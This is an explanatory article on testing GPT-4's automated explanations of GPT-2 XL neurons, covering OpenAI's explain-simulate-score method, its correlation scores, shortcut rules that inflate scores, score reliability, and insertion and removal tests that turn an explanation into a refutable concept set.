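# Testing automated explanations of GPT-2 neurons by inserting and removing the concept they name

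## How GPT-4 came to explain and score the neurons of GPT-2

An automated neuron explanation is a short phrase, written by one language model, that describes what a single unit inside another language model responds to, such as "days of the week" or "color-related words". In May 2023, OpenAI researchers published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 explained every neuron of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. They also scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's behaviour from the phrase alone.

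Insertion and removal tests are stricter. If a neuron responds to days of the week, adding "Tuesday" to a text should activate it, and it should stay inactive on a text that mentions no day of the week. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) built tests on this principle, mostly from separately written or collected sentences, and found high error rates even among the highest-scoring explanations.

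### What a neuron in GPT-2 XL computes

GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Each token is first turned into a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through 48 blocks in turn. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes each block as an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer brings information from other tokens into the vector. The feed-forward layer, which the literature usually calls an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms the result. The neurons that OpenAI explained are the units of these feed-forward layers, 6,400 in each.

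A neuron multiplies every entry of the vector by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for the number that comes out, the neuron's activation:

$$a = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

Here **x** is the vector at the token, **w** holds the neuron's weights, *b* is the constant, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. This function, the GELU, leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

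Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy neuron with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which give a weighted sum of 0.666. They use the ReLU, a simpler curve than GPT-2's GELU. The ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so their neuron outputs 0.666, while the GELU would give about 0.50. Another neuron in their example has a sum of about −3.02, which the ReLU turns into exactly zero and the GELU into roughly −0.004. A GPT-2 neuron at rest therefore tends to sit slightly below zero, and Huang and colleagues count a neuron as active wherever its activation is above zero.

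A feed-forward layer runs once for each token in the text, applying the same weights to that token's vector. Each neuron therefore has one activation per token, or 64 activations for a 64-token excerpt.

Attention layers have already added information from other tokens to the vector. In GPT-2, this information comes only from earlier tokens, because the model is trained to predict each next token and information from later tokens could reveal the answer. An activation can therefore depend only on the current token and those before it.

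*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists several neurons from the OpenAI study whose activation depends on the preceding words. One is active at "together", but only after "get". Another responds to words that make "from" a likely next token, before "from" appears. Because a neuron's activation depends only on the text so far, replacing a word to test the neuron can change its activation at that word and at later ones, but not at earlier ones.

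### Explain, simulate, score

The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates OpenAI's procedure with neuron 131 in layer 5, which according to GPT-4 responds to citations.

To produce such a phrase, the OpenAI team first ran GPT-2 XL over a large sample of its training text and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. Lee and colleagues put the sample at 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each; Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000. For each neuron, the team picked five excerpts with the strongest activations and passed them to GPT-4, which acted as the explainer. The prompt opened with a few solved examples and listed each token beside its activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applies the same protocol to units of a different kind, rescales the activations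 to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then had to infer what the tokens with high activations had in common and describe it in a short phrase.

The excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly were deliberately chosen. Atkinson and Feucht report that they worked better for the explainer than random ones, and Pichat and colleagues add that including tokens with lower activations reduced the scores. The drawback is that explanations are based on a neuron's most extreme activations.

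GPT-4 then also acted as the simulator. It received the phrase and a text without activations, and had to predict the activation at every token. This step uses the probabilities that the simulator assigns to its possible answers. Lee and colleagues could not obtain these for GPT-4, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead when they repeated the procedure. For neuron 131, the survey prints a passage that quotes the Testament of Moses and ends with a bracketed reference to chapter and verse. It shows the passage once with the real activations and once with the simulated ones, and presents the match as confirmation that the neuron responds to citations. The passage only illustrates the method, since the score is based on more text.

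Huang and colleagues describe the scoring text as ten excerpts, five with top activations and five drawn at random, totaling 640 tokens. Accounts differ on whether the explainer had already been given the five top-activation excerpts. Pichat and colleagues write that the simulator worked on the same sequences as the explainer. Lee and colleagues, who used OpenAI's code, describe the scoring excerpts as unseen, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* also sets aside fresh excerpts for scoring. The top-activation excerpts are included because most neurons are active so rarely that a handful of random excerpts, though a fairer sample, would probably contain no activity to predict.

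The last step compares the two series of numbers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out the calculation in OpenAI's released code, which is an ordinary Pearson correlation over the tokens of all excerpts pooled together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the real activation at token *i*, *s*ᵢ is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. The result, called the simulation score, is 1 when the two series rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated.

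Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activations on five successive tokens are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0 scores 0.97, although it misses the weak response at the end. A simulator that predicts 10 on the second token and 0 on the others scores −0.32. Chen notes that multiplying all the predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the correlation, so the simulator has to match the pattern of the activations but not their absolute size.

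Bills and colleagues also devised a more direct score, which replaces the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 with the simulated ones. It required too much computation for routine use, so they usually scored explanations by correlation instead.

### The released explanations and their scores

The procedure covered 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. OpenAI released each neuron's explanation, score and simulated activations, along with a website for browsing the neurons. The release notes, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, also list several sets of text for every neuron: the excerpts with the highest activations, samples from different ranges of activation, and a completely random sample. Outside researchers can therefore check an explanation against the released data without running GPT-2, but they need the model to test it on newly written sentences.

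According to an August 2023 correction in the same notes, OpenAI had run the models with an optimised version of the GELU instead of the original, which shifted the activations slightly. For GPT-2 Small, the median shift was 0.009 and the 99th percentile was 0.084; the notes include no figures for GPT-2 XL. Errors of this size hardly affect a correlation that large activations dominate. They could matter for a test based only on whether an activation is above zero, because a value very close to zero may change sign.

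Most of the explanations scored poorly, as OpenAI said from the start. Pichat and colleagues give the average score as 0.15, and Chen found a mean of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons. Scores fall in deeper layers, and most of the thousand best-scoring neurons are in the early layers. OpenAI counted over 1,000 explanations that scored at least 0.8, the level at which an explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest behaviour, according to GPT-4's scoring. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. Even the higher count is less than 0.6% of the neurons, and OpenAI found that most of the neurons GPT-4 explained well were of little interest.

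A low score may mean that GPT-4 overlooked a pattern, or that the neuron has no pattern that a phrase can describe. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Human explanations scored better than GPT-4's, and the average score rose as the team used more capable explainers. Pichat and colleagues also report that the phrases tended to be too general for the tokens they were meant to cover, as the OpenAI team had noticed. But the human explanations also scored low. And when Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same kind of information in five prompt formats, its explanations of randomly chosen neurons averaged between 0.119 and 0.124 in every format. (These figures come from the weaker simulator, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's own.) Better prompting, at least, does not seem to raise the typical neuron's score much.

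### Neurons with several meanings

Part of the trouble is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from an image classifier, where one neuron was highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars, and another on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Language models have such neurons too. Feucht and Bau describe work by Wes Gurnee and coauthors, who found neurons in early layers that respond to an assortment of rare word sequences, and neurons in middle layers with a single clear meaning, such as one that marks text as Python code.

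The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model has use for many more concepts than it has neurons in a layer, so concepts have to share neurons. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that an active neuron therefore no longer reveals which of its concepts is present. If a network consisted only of matrix multiplications, one could rotate its internal coordinates freely without changing the output, so no coordinate would be special. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* points out that the activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. This favors aligning concepts with individual neurons during training, but not strongly enough to eliminate polysemantic neurons.

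An experiment by Bills and colleagues suggests how much this lowers explanation scores. They searched for directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, by adjusting the weights step by step so that GPT-4's explanation of the combination scored higher. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.718 for the directions found in layer 10, against 0.147 for the neurons of that layer. The comparison favours the directions, since the search optimised the same score used to evaluate them. Still, a gap this wide is hard to attribute to the explainer, which was the same in both cases.

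Suppose a neuron responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If all five excerpts that GPT-4 receives happen to mention Socrates, its explanation will name only Socrates. The neuron will then activate on text about Socrates, as the explanation predicts, but also on text about Los Angeles, where the explanation predicts no activation.

### The limits that OpenAI stated

OpenAI published the explanations with a list of reservations. The first is that a short phrase cannot fully describe a complicated neuron, which may be polysemantic or may represent a single concept that people have no word for. The method also takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues found that the original explanation prompt averaged 2,338 tokens, or about 700 million tokens for all the neurons of GPT-2 XL, not counting simulation.

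Another limitation is that an explanation describes which text activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word, or it might help it count sentences. "Full stops" would be a correct explanation in both cases, and inserting or deleting text cannot distinguish them if one measures only this neuron's activation.

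The limitation most relevant to insertion and removal is that the explanations describe a correlation. The method does not examine the mechanism that produces an activation, and OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to score it. Neuron 131 illustrates the problem. Citations in ordinary web text come with brackets, digits and colons, so a neuron that responded only to digits in brackets would look much like a citation neuron on most of the excerpts. The two explanations predict different activations for a citation without digits or for a bracketed price.

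## What a high simulation score leaves untested

An explanation such as "citations" is a claim about how a neuron responds to any text, but its score is based on only ten excerpts. If the explanation is wrong about something that does not appear in those excerpts, the score does not fall.

### An error that ten excerpts rarely expose

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Of the ten excerpts, the five with the highest activations all contain "2000", where the simulator's predictions are right. On "2001", the simulator would predict activation but the neuron would not activate, which they call a Type I error. The score would reflect this error only if "2001" happened to appear in one of those five excerpts or in one of the five random ones.

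Suppose that a fraction *p* of all excerpts in the corpus contains "2001". A random excerpt lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and all five lack it with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. The chance that at least one of them exposes the error is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

This is about 0.5% when *p* is 0.1% and 4.9% when *p* is 1%. In all other cases, an explanation that is wrong about one of its two years can still get a perfect score.

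The lower value of *p* is realistic for a narrow concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a frequency of 0.001 to simulate a rare concept and notes that fine-grained concepts are often this rare. OpenAI would have needed about 300 random excerpts per neuron for a 95% chance of including "2001" at *p* = 1%, and about 3,000 at *p* = 0.1%.

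Even when "2001" appears, the score may not fall by much. Suppose the neuron's activation is 10 at one token in each of the top five excerpts and 0 at the remaining 635 tokens. If the simulator's only mistake is to predict 10 instead of 0 at a single "2001", the correlation is still 0.91. Three such mistakes are needed to bring it below OpenAI's threshold of 0.8.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) classes such an explanation as too generic, like "animals" for a neuron that activates only on dogs. It calls this a common failure, in which the inputs with the highest activations all share a concept but other inputs with the same concept do not activate the neuron. An explanation can also be too specific, like "black cat" for a neuron that activates on all cats. The neuron then activates on inputs where the explanation predicts it won't, which is a Type II error. The ten excerpts are not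 much better at exposing this error. If the neuron responds less strongly to other cats, they will not be in the top five, and the formula above gives the chance that one of them appears in the random five.

Huang and colleagues take their test strings from the explanation itself, so they don't rely on luck. For "year 2000 and 2001", half of the test sentences would contain "2001", and the neuron would not activate on them.

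A wrong explanation can also score well because GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and simulated neurons from them. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which applies simulation to vision models, warns that using the same model for both roles may overestimate the quality of explanations, since the same misunderstanding can affect both. If GPT-4 wrote "conjunctions" where it meant prepositions, and then read the word the same way when simulating, its predictions would match the neuron even though the explanation would mislead anyone else.

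### A rule that never uses the explanation

In an October 2026 preprint, Chen tested how well one can predict a neuron's activations without any explanation. For each of the 400 sampled neurons, Chen predicted 1 at every token of the first five excerpts in the file and 0 at every token of the others. These predictions score 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, and they score higher than GPT-4's on 287 of the 400 neurons.

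The rule works because OpenAI's release lists each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. For 398 of the 400 neurons, these five rank above every later excerpt, so an excerpt's position in the file indicates whether the neuron is highly active somewhere in it. The rule gives every token in an excerpt the same value, so it contains no information about which word activates the neuron.

Such a rule scores best on neurons that are active at many tokens of their top excerpts. For a neuron that has the same activation at a few tokens in each top excerpt and zero activation everywhere else, the rule would score only 0.09 with one active token per excerpt, but 0.22 with six.

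The result shows how much of the score can come from the way OpenAI assembled the test data. GPT-4's simulator never saw the order, so it could not have exploited it. The 0.227 figure is optimistic because Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, and it comes from a single preprint.

Chen used the same 400 neurons for several other comparisons. Chen gave GPT-4's explanations to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of generating text, and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with open weights. As a control, Chen also gave Jev explanations written for other neurons.

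| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4, using its own explanations | 0.160 |
| Jev, using GPT-4's explanations | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using GPT-4's explanations | 0.125 |
| Jev, using shuffled explanations | 0.017 |
| 1 on the middle token of each excerpt, 0 elsewhere | 0.004 |
| 1 on the first five excerpts, 0 elsewhere | 0.227 |
| The true average activation of each excerpt | 0.288 |

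Chen calls a rule explanation-free if it depends only on how the test items were built, such as a token's position or the excerpt it belongs to, and ignores both the text and the explanation. A score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and drops when the explanations are shuffled. Jev's scores on OpenAI's data clearly drop after shuffling, but they are lower than the order rule's. Strictly, though, Chen's criterion applies to rules fixed in advance.

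Other test sets also have shortcuts. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the units of language models, stores excerpts for features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active units, called features. For 500 random features of one such autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, the stored excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of those that activate the feature, the activation peaks at the middle token. Predicting 1 at the middle token and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.732. This shortcut doesn't work on OpenAI's neurons, as the table shows.

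Neuronpedia's stored scores come from a different test, called fuzzing, in which a language model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked has an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over active and inactive excerpts, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, and the result depends partly on that reconstruction. With random marks on the inactive excerpts, the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880.

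It is less clear whether these shortcuts change anyone's conclusions. Chen had Jev simulate 49 of the GPT-2 Small features twice, once on the stored excerpts and once on longer excerpts whose peaks could fall anywhere. The average correlation fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features ranked similarly both times, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen concludes that the preprint has not shown any harm to the rankings. The danger is greater for a scorer that learns from such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored excerpts of other features, and it reached 0.526 on held-out features, compared with 0.438 for the same model trained without any explanations.

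### Separating the excerpt from the token

To predict a neuron's activations well, a simulator has to find the excerpts in which the neuron is active, and then the right tokens inside them. The correlation combines both abilities into one number, but Chen gives a formula that separates them:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{1-\eta_a^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_s^2} \;+\; r_b\,\eta_a\,\eta_s$$

The first term is the part within excerpts, where *r_w* is the correlation between the real and simulated activations after subtracting each set's own excerpt averages. The second term is the part between excerpts, where *r_b* is the correlation between the real and simulated excerpt averages. η² is the share of the variance that comes from differences between excerpt averages, with subscript *a* for the real activations and *s* for the simulated ones.

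The order rule predicts the same value throughout each excerpt, so all of its variance lies between excerpts and η*ₛ* is 1. The first term is then zero, and the score is *r_b*η*ₐ*, which cannot exceed η*ₐ*. Across the 400 neurons, η*ₐ* averages 0.288, the figure in the last row of the table. The order rule therefore gets almost four fifths of the maximum score for predictions that don't vary within an excerpt.

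For GPT-4's simulations, Chen reports averages of 0.143 for *r*ᵥᵥ, 0.270 for *r_b* and 0.296 for η*ₛ*. Putting these into the formula gives roughly 0.13 within excerpts and 0.02 between them. This estimate is crude, because an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages, and it may understate the second term. It still suggests that most of GPT-4's score came from picking out tokens within excerpts, which the order rule cannot do. The rule wins because, on a typical neuron, knowing which excerpts are active raises the score more than GPT-4's modest success at finding the tokens.

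As a simulator, Jev scores 0.037 higher than GPT-4, but 0.027 of this comes from differences between excerpts and only 0.010 from differences within them. When Chen compared the ranks of the activations instead of their values, Jev had no detectable lead (0.074 for Jev, 0.083 for GPT-4).

A broad explanation can benefit in the same way. Suppose a neuron activates on the surnames of baseball players and its explanation is just "baseball". A simulator that predicts moderate activity at every token of a baseball report will score above zero without identifying any surnames, because the top excerpts are baseball reports and most random excerpts are not. Testing the neuron on a sentence about baseball that names no player would show that the explanation is too broad.

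### How far the score changes with the examples

OpenAI published one score per neuron, from one set of excerpts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such scores depend on the choice of text by repeating the scoring under different conditions. The study used sparse-autoencoder features in two other models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, with Gemini Flash as the simulator.

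In one experiment they made five random draws for each feature. Each draw took ten of the feature's 100 top-activating excerpts and produced a new explanation and a new score. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and σ²within is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means that repeated scores of each feature are identical, while 0 means that two scores of the same feature are no more alike than scores of different features. Researchers usually consider an ICC below 0.5 poor.

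| What changed between scorings | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.021 | −0.049 |
| Corpus | 0.028 | 0.155 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.568 | 0.435 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.860 | 0.930 |

The simulation scores have no measurable reliability across draws. One Pythia feature received nearly the same explanation five times, a phrase about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the scoring text, not from changes in the explanations.

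Some of it may come from their set-up, however. On Pythia, the average over all features was 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. Independent chance variation in each feature's score would mostly cancel out over more than 200 features, so it cannot explain this gap. The five draws also fall in the same order on Apertus, where the averages run from 0.459 down to −0.128. This suggests a cause shared by all features within a draw, perhaps a common random seed. The paper also describes token-by-token predictions, but the printed prompt is for one number per text. If they used that prompt, each score is based on far fewer numbers than OpenAI's 640.

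The features' rankings also differed between draws, which a shift that affected every feature equally would not cause. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as random lists would (0.82 times the overlap expected by chance on Pythia and 0.97 times on Apertus). The size of the effect is uncertain, but picking out the "best-explained" features from a single draw looks unreliable in this set-up.

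The corpus experiment used the Pile (a mixed collection of texts on which the autoencoders were trained), general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. The average scores on Pythia were steadier, between 0.567 and 0.705, but individual features changed a lot. One feature scored 0.813 on the Pile with an explanation about products and services, and 0.444 on Wikipedia with one about disclosures and directives. Some of these differences may be real, since a feature can respond to different things in code and in prose. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and the general web text, where this explanation is less likely.

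These figures do not carry over directly to GPT-2 XL, because the units, models and simulator are different. OpenAI also always used the excerpts with the highest activations, so repeating its procedure on the same corpus would mainly change the five random excerpts. The published scores may therefore be more stable than the ICCs suggest. Still, we can't tell from one set of ten excerpts how much a neuron's score would change with another set.

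### What the score still measures

The scores do depend on what the explanations say. When Chen shuffled the explanations among the 400 neurons, Jev's average fell from 0.197 to 0.017, and the correct explanation did better on 334 of them. This also suggests that GPT-4's explanations are not written in a private code, because a different model could use them at least as well as GPT-4 did. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, rewording an explanation changed its score little, so the simulator was apparently responding to the meaning. (Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases as well as the predictions, which may make the agreement look better than it is.)

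The signal also persists when the excerpts contain fewer clues. On the GPT-2 Small features, with peaks at random positions, Jev averaged 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from differences within excerpts, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with the correct explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

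Chen's formula also implies that the order rule is a smaller problem for the best scores than for the average one, because the between-excerpt part of a score cannot exceed η*ₐ*. For a neuron with the average value of 0.288, a score of 0.8 would need at least 0.51 from within excerpts. Neurons that are active throughout their top excerpts can have a higher η*ₐ*, but for most others, an explanation cannot reach 0.8 unless it helps the simulator locate the strongest activations token by token.

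A high simulation score provides useful information about the text that OpenAI sampled, but much less about examples of the concept that were missing from that sample. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, higher scores among explanations already above 0.8 were not associated with better test results.

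## Turning an explanation into a prediction that a text can refute

Testing an explanation on new sentences requires deciding which of them should activate the neuron. In OpenAI's scoring, GPT-4 made this decision as it interpreted the explanation and simulated the neuron. For an insertion or removal test, the researcher must make the decision beforehand, and precisely enough to determine which activations would count against the explanation.

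### An explanation as a set of strings

"Years between 2000 and 2003" refers to four years, but a year is an abstract thing and a language model handles only text. Huang and colleagues therefore take the meaning of an explanation to be a set of strings, namely all those that refer to what the explanation describes. Let *C* be that set, *Q* the collection of strings in the test, and *a*(*q*) the neuron's activation on a string *q*. The explanation then amounts to this claim:

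$$\text{for every } q \in Q:\qquad a(q) > 0 \iff q \in C$$

In words, the neuron activates on every test string in the set and on no others. When a string has several tokens, *a*(*q*) is the highest activation among them.

The complete set is infinite. It contains "2001" but also "the year before 2002", and one can lengthen any member without changing what it refers to. Huang and colleagues replace it with a finite concept set, here "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". To complete *Q*, they add strings that do not belong, such as "pizza" and "\$5.75", on which the neuron should be inactive. The activations below are invented:

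| String | In the concept set? | Activation | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| "2000" | yes | 6.2 | correct |
| "2001" | yes | −0.02 | Type I error |
| "2002" | yes | 5.1 | correct |
| "2003" | yes | 0.3 | correct |
| "pizza" | no | −0.10 | correct |
| "\$5.75" | no | 0.4 | Type II error |

The claim covers every string in *Q*, so a single error of either kind refutes it. Huang and colleagues measure how often each kind of error occurs rather than rejecting an explanation at its first mistake.

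The list affects which explanations the test can refute. A neuron that responds only to digits would pass on the four years, but it would probably be inactive on "two thousand and one", which is one of those years in words. The same string can also refer to different things. "2001" is a year in "She moved in 2001" but a count in "The petition had 2001 signatures". And because GPT-2's activations depend on the preceding words, a string may activate a neuron in one sentence and not in another. A usable concept set therefore needs a rule about sentences as well as a list of strings.

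### Activation on the concept, activation only on the concept, and use

The double arrow joins two claims that can fail independently. Insertion tests check whether the neuron activates on the concept, and can find concept strings, like "2001" above, that don't activate it. Removal tests check whether it activates only on the concept, since it may still activate in text where the concept is absent.

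*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows why a test needs both checks, using an imaginary vision neuron that activates on pets. The six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the explanation "pet" passes both checks. "Dog" passes the first perfectly, because the neuron activates on both dogs, but it misses the cat. "Animal" covers every picture that activates the neuron, but the neuron is inactive on half of the animals.

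In the audit, precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. "Dog" therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, while "animal" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns that other researchers swap the two terms because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, rather than the explanation as a predictor of the neuron.

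Neither check shows that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept. Huang and colleagues adopt a distinction from Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov between information that a neuron encodes, so that an observer could read it off the activation, and information that the model uses in producing its output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* expresses the difference as two functions:

$$\text{input-based: } x \mapsto a(x) \qquad\qquad \text{output-based: } z \mapsto f(z,\, a_{\text{others}}(x))$$

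The input-based function maps a text *x* to the neuron's activation. The output-based function maps a value *z* to the model's output *f* when the neuron is set to *z* and the other neurons in the layer keep the values they have on *x*.

An explanation can be right about what activates a neuron and wrong about how the neuron affects the model's output, or the reverse. Suppose a neuron activates on exactly the right years, but several other neurons carry the same information. Its explanation would pass every insertion and removal test, even though changing the neuron's value would not change the output. A polysemantic neuron that responds to both years and pizza would fail a test of whether it activates only on years, but the model may still rely on it whenever it continues a date.

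Editing the text cannot show whether the model uses a neuron's activation, because a new word also changes many other activations. Testing this requires changing the activation itself and observing the output, as the audit does in its intervention mode. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests that an ideal explanation would describe both what activates the neuron and how the neuron affects the output, possibly in two different phrases.

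### Wordings that leave the concept set open

The phrase "years between 2000 and 2003" is unusually clear, but Huang and colleagues still had to decide that "between" includes the first and last year. Many of GPT-4's explanations are much more ambiguous. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A question mark should leave the neuron inactive if "specifically" narrows the description to periods, but should activate it if periods are only the main example. Similarly, it is unclear whether 1994 should activate a neuron described as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s".

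More than 30% of the explanations contain the words "related to". For "mentions of pizza and related food items", Huang and colleagues ask whether the phrase covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. The answer can decide the result. Suppose that one tester builds a concept set from pizza and its ingredients, and another from Italian dishes. They test the same neuron, again with invented behaviour, on the same eight strings:

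| String | Neuron | Pizza and its ingredients | Italian dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | active | correct | correct |
| "mozzarella" | active | correct | Type II error |
| "dough" | active | correct | Type II error |
| "tomato sauce" | active | correct | Type II error |
| "lasagne" | inactive | correct | Type I error |
| "risotto" | inactive | correct | Type I error |
| "tiramisu" | inactive | correct | Type I error |
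| "bicycle" | inactive | correct | correct |

The explanation is right about all eight strings under the first tester's reading and right about two under the second's. A third tester who accepted both readings would find three Type I errors and no Type II errors. A tester who chose the set after seeing the activations could therefore decide whether the explanation passed or failed, so testers have to write down the set before running the model.

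Once both sets are definite, we can use the neuron's behaviour to decide between them. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes how researchers identified a "horse racing" neuron by searching for a concept that matched its activations. When they generated new contexts for it, they found that it responded to racing in general. For example, activity on a sentence about motor racing would be a Type II error for "horse racing" but a correct prediction for "racing".

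Some of the vagueness probably comes from the instructions to GPT-4. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's prompt, which requires a one-sentence summary and includes the line "Don't list examples of words." A tester would need such a list. In the paper's example, the activation is 6 at "networks", 4 at "Internet" and "telecommunications", 2 at "information", and 0 at "systems" and "infrastructures". The explanation is "Terminologies related to computer networks", which a reader could easily take to include network infrastructure.

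Since May 2025, Neuronpedia has used a version of the prompt that instructs the explainer to be concise and leave out wordings such as "phrases related to". This removes the most obvious source of doubt, but a tester still has to decide whether the explanation "pizza" covers "margherita".

The judge's instructions also affect which examples an explanation is taken to cover. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to language models that generate text by diffusion. A judge reads each explanation and picks out the examples that should activate the unit, under a prompt that says not to be "overly specific" in interpreting the explanation. This instruction widens every concept set in the study, so each explanation predicts activity on more examples. That makes Type II errors rarer and creates more opportunities for Type I errors.

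In the audit, GPT-3.5-turbo decided which strings belonged to each concept set, and Huang and colleagues then checked the results and discarded ambiguous sentences. Their error rates therefore describe clear cases and include no penalty for vague explanations. Huang and colleagues treat vagueness as a separate argument against natural-language explanations and suggest a programming language as a possible replacement.

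### What counts as active

The formal claim also depends on the threshold of zero. Zero is a natural choice for GPT-2 because the GELU is positive exactly when the neuron's weighted sum is positive. It also means the tester doesn't have to choose a separate threshold for every neuron. But with this threshold, the activations of 6.2 and 0.3 in the first table count as the same result, although the first is about twenty times the second.

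Raising the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), a study of image classifiers, compared several cut-offs, including one that counted any activation above zero as positive. The researchers chose a stricter rule, under which positive examples reach at least 80% of the neuron's maximum and negative ones at most 20%. If 6.2 is the maximum in the table of years, this rule makes "\$5.75" a correct prediction and "2003" a Type I error. Precision falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and recall rises from 0.75 to 1. Images between 20% and 80% belong to neither group, so they can't support or refute an explanation.

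A threshold of zero is especially easy for long strings to pass, because a single token above it is enough. If each token of an unrelated phrase had an independent 10% chance of a positive activation, a four-token phrase would count as active 34% of the time.

A zero in the audit also differs from a zero in the data given to GPT-4. On the 0-to-10 scale in OpenAI's prompt, any non-zero value marks a match, and higher values mark stronger matches. Scaling 6.2 to 10 and rounding to whole numbers turns an activation of 0.3 into 0. GPT-4 would treat that token as a non-match, while the audit would count the neuron as active there. Some of the audit's Type II errors could therefore come from weak activations that rounding hid from the explainer.

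One way to keep the information about strength is to predict a ranking, for example that every concept string activates the neuron more strongly than every other string. In the table of years, this holds for six of the eight pairs. A ranking claim needs no threshold, but explanations that are too narrow can pass the test. "The year 2000" would pass because 6.2 is the highest value in the table, even though the neuron is also strongly active on "2002". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found this weakness in a ranking measure called inverse AUC. When the researchers deleted half of the labels marking where a correct concept was present, the measure fell for only 53% of the units.

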